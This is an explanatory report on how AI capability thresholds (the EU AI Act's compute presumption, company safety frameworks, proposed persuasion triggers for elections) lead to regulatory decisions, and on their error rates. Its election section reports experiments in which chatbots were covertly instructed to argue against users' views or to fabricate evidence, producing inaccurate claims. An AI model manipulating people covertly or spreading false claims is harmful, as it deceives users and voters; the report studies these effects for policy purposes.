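# Error rates and gaming when AI capability thresholds trigger release or election-related decisions

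## How a capability threshold turns a test result into a decision

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a rule or company policy requires a decision or a safeguard. A developer can release an AI model that falls below the threshold as usual. If a model reaches it, the developer may have to submit the model for government review, delay release until better protections are in place, or meet extra obligations for as long as it offers the model. Governments and AI companies began adopting these thresholds in 2023 because they cannot observe the harm a model will cause before people use it, so they have to base these requirements on something they can measure beforehand.

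Several steps connect a worry about AI to a consequence for a particular model, and an error at any of them can misclassify the model. Someone first names a risk, such as attacks on power grids by people who could not have written the attack software themselves. Someone then chooses a capability that would make the attack feasible, or an easier-to-measure proxy for it, and sets a cut-off. The developer or an outside tester measures the model. An authority or the company itself then makes the designation, which is the formal decision that the model falls in the regulated class, and the consequence follows.

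The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, publicly sets out this whole chain. Article 51 concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. It defines a smaller class of these, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers have additional obligations.

### What each kind of threshold observes

| Threshold | What it observes directly | What it infers | When the figure is available |
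|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Very little; analysts estimate the chance and size of a harm from tests, forecasts and judgment | Whether the danger is tolerable | Late, and with wide uncertainty |
| Capability | Performance on particular tests | Ability outside the test, and the harm it would make possible | Once there is a model to test |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Capability, and through capability, risk | As an estimate, before training starts |
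| Company size | Revenue, staff or spending | Means to build advanced models and to bear the cost of compliance | From the accounts, whatever the model |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In practice it would take more chips or more time, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

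Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training, cloud companies can verify it, and a developer who uses less of it to avoid a rule will generally end up with a weaker model. They still regard it as a crude proxy, and want capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) attributes this weakness to using compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, so a definition can stray from its purpose at either step. Better algorithms also let developers build strong models below the compute threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, argues that algorithmic progress may quickly make compute a poor proxy, whereas Heim and Koessler expect a gradual shift.

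A capability test measures something closer to the danger, but its result depends heavily on the tester. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. If the tester does it badly, a capable model scores low, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Lawmakers can also combine thresholds, and joining them with "or" or "and" changes which models a law covers. In May 2024, California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed later that year, covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. The second condition widened the class to include efficient models that needed less compute. The final version narrowed it to models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost, so a model that became cheap to train would drop out. A cost floor like this works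 much like a company-size threshold, such as the annual revenue thresholds in some US state laws. Both spare small developers but are weak evidence of what any one model can do.

### One model goes through Article 51

The developer of a hypothetical model, M, plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP in training. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists several of the large-scale risks at issue: AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

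The law does not measure any of these in M. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, current as at 27 July 2026, M belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with appropriate tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, which are not legally binding, explains the phrase as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article sets no pass mark on any benchmark. Its only number is 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has these capabilities, so for most purposes the classification depends on compute.

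How to count training compute can also be disputed. A recital of the Act (a passage explaining the law's purpose) includes the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model before deployment. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the research linking compute to performance uses that figure and the later stages usually add little. M, at three times the cut-off, exceeds it under either method.

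Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, M's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of M meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice may therefore be due before training ends, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The developer may include arguments that M, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, M stops being classified as a model with systemic risk when the developer is told of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment M met the threshold. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout.

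Suppose a second invented model, N, used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and was just as capable as M. No presumption applies, so it is up to the Commission to designate N, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in an annex to the Act and include the size of the training data and the number of users. If it does designate N, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

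The Act reserves the word "designate" for this route, while M entered the class by presumption. The distinction doesn't affect error counts, since each model is either in the class or out of it. M's developer has strong reason to contest a mistaken inclusion, but a mistaken omission like N's lasts until an official or a panel member notices it. Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that an up-to-date list of the models in the class is published. An outsider would need that list to count either kind of error.

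The consequence for M is a set of duties, none of which bans its release. Its provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

### Moving the line

Article 51 targets "the most advanced models", which are a different set each year, but its compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in roughly 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only the leading models comes to cover many models behind them too.

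Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Whether a change is necessary is a matter of judgment, and there is evidence for both lowering and raising the compute threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since models now need less compute to reach the same ability. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as finding that models near the threshold pose little risk, or that the rule has begun to burden small developers.

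In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, citing an internal note, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. It added that tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, amended other parts of the Act but did not change the threshold.

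### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation of 20 July, which the law firm Sorainen (2026) summarises, sets out how the evaluations work, including access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to query a model.

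The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, cited in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit. That may be too few to test many models, so the Office will probably have to rely on what companies report about their own.

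### When the company sets the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024, and other developers have followed. The details differ and change often, but the general design is stable. Each company lists the dangers it takes seriously, describes for each a level of ability that would call for stronger protection, and tests its models against those levels during development. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company commits to having matching safeguards in place before releasing it.

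Suppose a company's framework sets its biology threshold at the ability to guide a novice through most steps of producing a pathogen. Testers report that a new model comes close, and the company's leadership has to decide whether "close" counts. It might release the model with filters on biology questions, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it back. The steps are the same as in Brussels, except that one organisation names the risk, sets the cut-off, runs the test and makes the designation, and that organisation also has a product waiting to be released.

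European law now draws on these documents. According to the European Commission's guidance on submissions, a provider following the Code of Practice, one accepted way of showing compliance with the AI Act, submits a Safety and Security Framework and a report on each model. There are no official standards for judging these submissions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. In an opinion piece, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still partly decide for themselves what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. The lack of official standards gives this objection some support.

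### When the model changes

A designation applies to a particular model, but other people can later alter or imitate that model. They can alter it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task. Fine-tuning is easiest when a model has open weights, meaning the developer has published its numerical parameters and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. People can imitate a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This can pass on much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

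Training compute is a poor measure of how much later changes to a model raise its capability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model M, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning typically took about 1 percent of the compute of the main training run, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP for M. Yet they cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can raise capability by the same amount as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

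### Five questions to put to any threshold

Each weak point in the chain corresponds to something that an evaluator could, at least in principle, measure.

1. How often does the threshold designate the wrong models? The answer depends on the target condition, the property that a designation should detect. The false-positive rate is the share of models lacking that property that end up designated anyway. The false-negative rate is the share of models having it that go undesignated, as N would until the Commission acted.
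2. How long does protection take to arrive? Time to mitigation runs from the day a dangerous capability is first available to the day an effective safeguard covers it.
3. How much risk is left? "Residual reach-adjusted risk", which is not an established term, means the expected harm remaining after mitigation, weighted by how many people the model reaches. Reach is the number of people who interact directly with the model in a given period.
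4. How much use escapes the rule? Leakage is the share of affected use that moves to models the rule does not cover, whether offshore releases or derivative models, which developers make by modifying another model or training on its outputs.
5. How many rules would fail together? "Threshold monoculture", also not an established term, means reliance by many rules or institutions on the same metric or test. If a dozen rules all used 10^25 FLOP, one capable model below that line would slip past every one of them.

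## Thresholds tied to elections

The European Commission lists the manipulation of people among the large-scale risks of advanced AI models, and much of the public worry about that risk centres on elections. A capability threshold for persuasion would target this risk. Testers would have a model argue politics with volunteers and measure how far their opinions moved. A shift larger than some cut-off would trigger a decision.

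Crossing a threshold could trigger four kinds of election-related decision. A regulator or company could delay a new model's release until after a vote. It could keep the model available but tighten its safeguards during the campaign, for example by blocking partisan appeals. It could require chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and who pays for it. In an emergency, it could withdraw a model that people already use. An unnecessary withdrawal would do far more harm than an unnecessary label, which only adds a line of text to the screen, because everyone who relied on the model for work or study would lose access to it, possibly in the week when they want to know where to vote.

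### What triggers election rules today

Canada's election law, the EU's AI Act, and the plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for the 2026 US midterms do not tie any of these decisions to a measured persuasion score.

In the EU, manipulation matters mainly after a model has entered the regulated class, when its provider must address it as a systemic risk. There is no official standard for the safety frameworks that providers submit under the Code of Practice, so the company sets any persuasiveness threshold for extra protection. The Commission could in principle use its recall power for an emergency withdrawal, but the Act does not tie that power to a persuasion score.

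The companies' election plans restrict how people use their products. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, prohibits users from creating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and keeps political advertisements off the platform. OpenAI also began answering requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons instead of realistic images. The approaching vote, rather than a test result, prompted this tighter safeguard. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found broadly similar plans at OpenAI and Anthropic, and no clear election policy at xAI.

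Anthropic has come closest to running a relevant test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) covers how it measures political bias, and Bernard reports that the company also tested whether its models comply with improper election requests, including requests to run a campaign autonomously. Those tests measure whether a model complies but not how many people's minds it would change if it did.

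Election law relies on facts other than AI capability, chiefly the date, the money spent and the audience someone paid to reach. Officials can check these without running an experiment. None of them depends on how good the message is, so the same labelling rules apply to all advertisements, whatever their quality.

### Canada's "placement cost" test

*Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for the Montreal research institute Mila, explains how the Canada Elections Act handles a political chatbot. During the regulated pre-election and election periods, an advertisement for a party or candidate must name whoever authorised it, and qualifying online platforms must keep a public register of such advertisements. Both duties apply only if the message counts as advertising. For online messages, Elections Canada, which administers the rules, asks whether the message has, or would normally have,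 a "placement cost", meaning a charge for advertising space or for paid access to an audience.

The example in the table is a hypothetical chatbot that a party builds to argue for its candidate. Only the place and time change across the table, while the software and its effect on voters stay the same.

| Where and when the chatbot runs | Placement cost | Sponsor's name and public register | Spending limit |
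|---|---|---|---|
| In a paid box on a news site, during the campaign | Yes | Required, the register only on qualifying platforms | Costs count |
| On the party's own website, during the campaign | No | Not required | Costs count |
| On the party's own website, between elections | No | Not required | Costs do not count, unless the chatbot is still running when the campaign starts |

The test does not cover a chatbot on a party's own website, which may hold thousands of persuasive conversations without having to identify its sponsor or disclose that it is a machine. Visitors to a party's website can at least guess who is behind the chatbot. The lack of disclosure matters more when an outside group runs the site, or when the chatbot reaches people by email or text message, which also involve no placement cost.

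Lin wants Elections Canada to confirm that paying another site to host or promote a chatbot is a placement cost, and wants Parliament to require a notice of AI use and sponsorship year-round. Sponsors would also keep a written record of what they told the chatbot to promote or oppose. Lin also suggests a broader reading, in which the computing charge for each conversation is itself a placement cost. That would cover the website chatbot, but it stretches a test about buying access to an audience.

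Lin co-wrote both of the persuasion papers that made news in December 2025, and the brief relies heavily on them. But the duties it proposes would apply to any partisan chatbot, however unpersuasive, so enforcing them would not require measuring persuasion.

### The experiments of December 2025

*Nature* and *Science* published the two papers on 4 December 2025. The *Nature* team had chatbots argue for real candidates during real campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same journal, describes the American experiment. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by around 2 to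 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed that candidate, and roughly a third of it remained a month later.

Effects varied considerably by place. In Massachusetts, they reached double digits on the same scale for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In Canada's 2025 federal election, according to Lin, one in 11 participants who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched their stated vote to him, as did one in 13 of those who talked to a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, who switched to Poilievre. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, also reports significant shifts in Poland. These figures are hard to compare because the American one is an average movement along a scale, which can come from many people shifting slightly without changing sides, while the Canadian ones count people who named a different choice.

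*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Science* paper, examines what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared participants' answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The four commercial models in the last experiment moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

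A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. Ten times more training compute was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points in persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points. A compute threshold would therefore be a poor substitute for a persuasion threshold.

The team also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how far a given reply would shift the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose among them. This added 2.3 points on average to open-weight models. The small Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, and training open models to imitate successful past conversations added almost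 nothing.

Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, whereas giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. However, when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

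The chatbots' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. When the team told a model to fabricate evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote both papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot pressed for more facts appears to run short of true ones. Vargiu and Nai report that in the *Nature* experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, across countries and models.

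These results are the main evidence for an election trigger, but showing that chatbots persuade is not enough to justify one. Testers must be able to measure persuasion reliably, and their measurements must predict votes. The cut-off must separate some models from others, and restricting the models above it must prevent more harm than it causes to speech and voters' access to information.

### Measuring persuasion

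Persuasion is in some ways easier to test than the other dangers in company safety frameworks, since researchers don't have to simulate an attack. They can randomly assign people to conversations and ask them what they think. The basic finding that AI can persuade people has also held up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

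A model's score, however, also depends on how it is tested. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models from 2025 on two American issues, with 12,988 participants. GPT-4.1 moved 12.7 percent of people to the side it argued for when told to argue from information, and 17.1 percent when told simply to persuade. The information instruction slightly helped the other three models. A tester who used only that instruction would have underrated GPT-4.1 because of poor elicitation.

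It would help if a regulator tested all models side by side, using the same issues, instructions and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on both issues that Chen and colleagues used, so some of the ordering holds across issues. The evidence supports a ranking of models under fixed conditions, but a figure such as "15 points" means little unless those conditions are reported with it.

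### From trial results to votes

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. They write that the outsized effects many predicted for 2024 did not appear, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed the effects AI did have. *Generative AI and elections*, an excerpt from the same work published by the Reuters Institute, lists their reasons, including that mass persuasion is hard, that campaigns struggle to reach the people they want, and that AI-driven microtargeting (tailoring messages to narrow groups or individuals) achieves little.

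Their essay came out in July 2025, before the two papers were published. The papers weaken part of it, because chatbots turned out to persuade well without microtargeting. Its point about reaching people is now stronger because it has been tested.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some users' chatbots received hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.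 The researchers estimate that in a ballot on universal basic income, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In its hidden campaign, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Users who gave the chatbot more openings heard its case more often but were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less inclined to keep using it.

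Voters rarely start such conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent.

Opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, this raised signing by 19.7 points. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no relationship to the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). Arguing from information changed opinions a lot but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Most of the opinion change came from people who had not supported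 the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at getting a party's own supporters to the polls.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their debate participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in the last weeks before a vote therefore matters much more than one several months earlier. This favours safeguards that apply during a campaign over a threshold that applies all year.

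Defenders of a trigger can still reasonably reply that Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their hidden instructions mild, whereas a campaign can text voters openly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations. Olejnik expects AI to decide some close contests. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election, and the number of votes involved depends on how many people the chatbot reaches.

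None of this evidence shows that trial scores predict votes. The experiments recorded stated preferences, signatures and small donations. According to Nature Asia, participants in the American trial knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A score measures how much a chatbot can influence someone who has agreed to listen, and the likely effect on an election depends at least as much on how often people do listen.

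### Drawing a line between models

A cut-off would have to be based on results like those from Chen and colleagues. Their figures give the share of participants, in percentage points, whom the chatbot or advertisement moved to the side it argued for.

| | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
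| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The advertisement figure for the minimum wage is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. Each model's score could be off by 2 or 3 points in either direction, which is most of the gap between the best and worst models.

Suppose a regulator had set the cut-off at 15 points. It would have designated all four models if it tested them on immigration, but only Claude Sonnet 4 if it tested them on the minimum wage. At 20 points, it would have designated two models on immigration, with Gemini less than a point above the cut-off, and none on the minimum wage. The topic shifts the scores more than the choice of model does. If the regulator instead designated any model that persuades better than a campaign advertisement, which sounds like a natural standard, every model would qualify on both issues.

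A threshold that catches every leading model could still mark the point at which a whole generation of models needs some safeguards. But it would no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest, and a rule covering all large chatbots would do the same job without testing. The threshold would also work poorly for small models, because training for persuasion can make a small open-weight model as persuasive as a commercial one.

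Rules might work better if they targeted how a chatbot operates. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI models write at human length and speed, about 55 words per message after a wait of a minute and a half. Without this restriction, the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restriction cut their effect by 4.2 points and eliminated their advantage over the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching against the AI. This reduction is as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the table. A cap on message length in political conversations would be simple to check, although a campaign running its own copy of an open-weight model could ignore it.

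### Speech and voter information

Even a trigger that identified the right models could do more harm than good. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, writing for The Future of Free Speech, argues that the evidence from 2024 did not support the fears about AI, and cites an Alan Turing Institute study that found no significant sign of AI changing results in several European elections. Rules based on those fears could limit legitimate expression. *Preparing for Generative AI in the 2024 Election*, a 2023 white paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Canes-Wrone and colleagues, lists benefits that voters could lose. Chatbots can summarise policies, help people compare candidates and give poorly funded campaigns some of the tools of rich ones. They can also direct people to official information. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT now gives American users registration deadlines and polling places that the nonprofit Democracy Works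 compiles with election officials.

Delaying a model's release until after an election is a clumsy way to deal with political persuasion, because it also delays every use unrelated to the election. The Claude figures suggest that about one conversation in 200 concerns elections.

The accuracy findings are the best answer to the speech objection, because people seem unable to protect themselves against a chatbot's false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong and how much listeners thought the persuader had made things up. The usual hope that voters will sort good arguments from bad therefore looks optimistic when one side can produce dozens of claims in 15 minutes.

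That is a reason to worry about accuracy, though, which a persuasion threshold does not measure. Such a threshold would block a model that changed people's minds with true and relevant facts, which is roughly the purpose of voter education, and allow one that made false claims less convincingly.

The balance depends on which of the four decisions the threshold triggers. Delaying or withdrawing a general-purpose model restricts the most speech, and nobody has shown that it has a benefit. Tighter safeguards during a campaign restrict less speech if they target a specific use, as OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages does, and leave ordinary political questions alone.

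Disclosure is the least restrictive option, but it may achieve little unless the notice gives voters the right information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not reduced its persuasive effect in past research. A chatbot's perceived politics may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue for economists' consensus views, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. If that carries over to campaigns, a notice that names the sponsoring party should protect voters better than one that only labels the chatbot as AI. The Canadian rules do not require a chatbot on its sponsor's own website to name that sponsor.

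### When the government in power makes the decision

A government seeking re-election has an interest in which chatbots voters can use and what those chatbots tell them. A persuasion threshold would give it several ways to act on that interest while appearing to follow a test. It could choose the test topic, and in Chen and colleagues' results the topic determines whether a 15-point cut-off flags one model or four. It could also test a disfavoured company's model first, or declare an emergency in the last week of a close race.

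The pressure can have an effect even without a formal decision. Bernard describes American AI companies preparing for the midterms while critics on the right accused their models of bias against conservatives. He recalls that Donald Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail after Zuckerberg made a politically neutral donation to help run the 2020 election. A company facing such pressure might soften its chatbot's answers about the government to avoid an unfavourable designation, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

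Leaving the decision to the companies would only replace one interested party with another. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive models can sway an election by choosing which positions the models argue for. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues warn that safety rules such as licensing may leave fewer firms with that power. They also worry more about the perception of manipulation than about its direct effect on results. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, similarly fears a slow loss of trust in institutions more than a stolen election. A ministry that removed a popular chatbot days before a vote could damage trust in this way, even if its evidence was sound.

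Canada's division of labour offers a partial remedy. Elections Canada administers the rules and audits spending, while the independent Commissioner of Canada Elections decides on enforcement. A persuasion threshold could follow the same pattern. An independent body would publish the topics, the instructions and the cut-off well before the campaign, test every model with more than a certain number of users, and release all the results together. Any restriction would lapse after polling day unless a court extended it.

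Advance rules of this kind suit release delays, campaign safeguards and disclosure, but not emergency withdrawal, which is meant for events that nobody foresaw. Requiring approval from a judge or from opposition parties would make the withdrawal power harder to abuse, but the added delay may make it too late to help in the final days of a campaign.

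## False positives and false negatives in designating models

A regulator may restrict the wrong chatbot before an election, and a company may hold back a harmless model for fear of weapons misuse. Counting such mistakes requires first defining the target condition, the property that the designation is meant to detect.

### Choosing the target condition

M and N, the invented models from earlier, are equally capable, but only M used enough training compute to enter the EU's regulated class. Suppose both match the most advanced models on general tasks, and neither could help a novice build a weapon. If the law is meant to cover the most generally capable models, N is a false negative; if it is meant to cover models that could help a novice build a weapon, M is a false positive.

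| Target condition | M, designated | N, not designated |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Correct | Correct |
| General ability that matches the most advanced models | Correct | False negative |
| Ability to help a novice build a weapon | False positive | Correct |

If the target is compute itself, the only possible errors are mistakes in counting operations. A regulator could then truthfully report an error rate of zero without having learned anything about how dangerous the models are. *Thomson* (2026), for example, describes a model made by continuing the training of an existing one. It estimates that the larger version took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold, and concludes that this version falls outside the systemic-risk tier. That settles the model's legal status without showing what the model can do.

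Company thresholds describe the danger more directly. Anthropic defines one of its weapons thresholds as "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition does not quantify "significantly", so two evaluators could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a model meets the threshold.

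The target could also be risk itself, such as a limit on how far a model may raise the chance of a given attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers this the most principled choice, but considers risk estimates too unreliable to decide individual cases. It recommends using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines errors by whether the scrutiny fits the risk, so a model that receives a weak audit when it needed a strong one counts as a false negative.

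In the calculations that follow, "dangerous" means having the target condition, whatever the regulator has chosen.

### Forty models

Suppose a regulator tests 40 models, of which 8 are dangerous, and designates every model that the test flags. The test flags 85 percent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and passes 90 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). Its false-negative rate is therefore 15 percent and its false-positive rate 10 percent. These numbers are invented. The table contains fractions of a model because it gives averages over many repetitions.

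| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated | 6.8 (true positives) | 3.2 (false positives) | 10 |
| Not designated | 1.2 (false negatives) | 28.8 (true negatives) | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The false-positive rate is 10 percent, because 3.2 of the 32 harmless models are mistakenly designated. Since only 10 models are designated in total, those 3.2 mistakes make up 32 percent of designations. People easily confuse the two figures, and a developer whose model has just been designated mostly wants to know the share of designations that are wrong.

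Suppose a test flags 85 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. If 2 of 40 models are dangerous, the test flags an average of 1.7 dangerous models and 3.8 harmless ones, so about 69 percent of designations are wrong. A press report that two-thirds of designated models turned out harmless would therefore be weak evidence of a bad test, because a fairly good test produces the same result when dangerous models are rare. A regulator could also make its designations look more accurate by waiting until most leading models were dangerous, but this would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

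A single sensitivity figure also hides which dangerous models the test misses. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and assume that tests have some sensitivity r at each level of it. If the threshold is at y* and the model's true level is y, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

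If r is 1 everywhere (an invented value), the tests have about a 10 percent chance of detecting a model that is 0.1 units above the threshold, 63 percent at one unit and 86 percent at two. A sensitivity of 85 percent could thus come from a test that nearly always detects models far above the threshold but misses most of those that have just crossed it. Bova and colleagues' model has no false positives because it assumes that an AI system always fails a test pitched above its true level, but real tests can produce both false positives and false negatives.

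### What a clean record among eight models can show

An evaluator in real life doesn't know the sensitivity and has to estimate it from a handful of dangerous models. Suppose the test flags all 8. The observed false-negative rate is zero, but a test with a true miss rate of m would produce this record with probability (1 − m)^8. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

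If a test catches all 8 of the dangerous models it is tried on, the evaluator can conclude with one-sided 95 percent confidence only that it misses no more than about 31 percent of dangerous models. A test with a true miss rate of 15 percent would catch all 8 more than a quarter of the time. With 2 dangerous models the limit is 78 percent, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about the miss rate. Bringing the limit below 10 percent takes 29 dangerous models without a miss, and bringing it below 5 percent takes 59. That many dangerous models may not exist.

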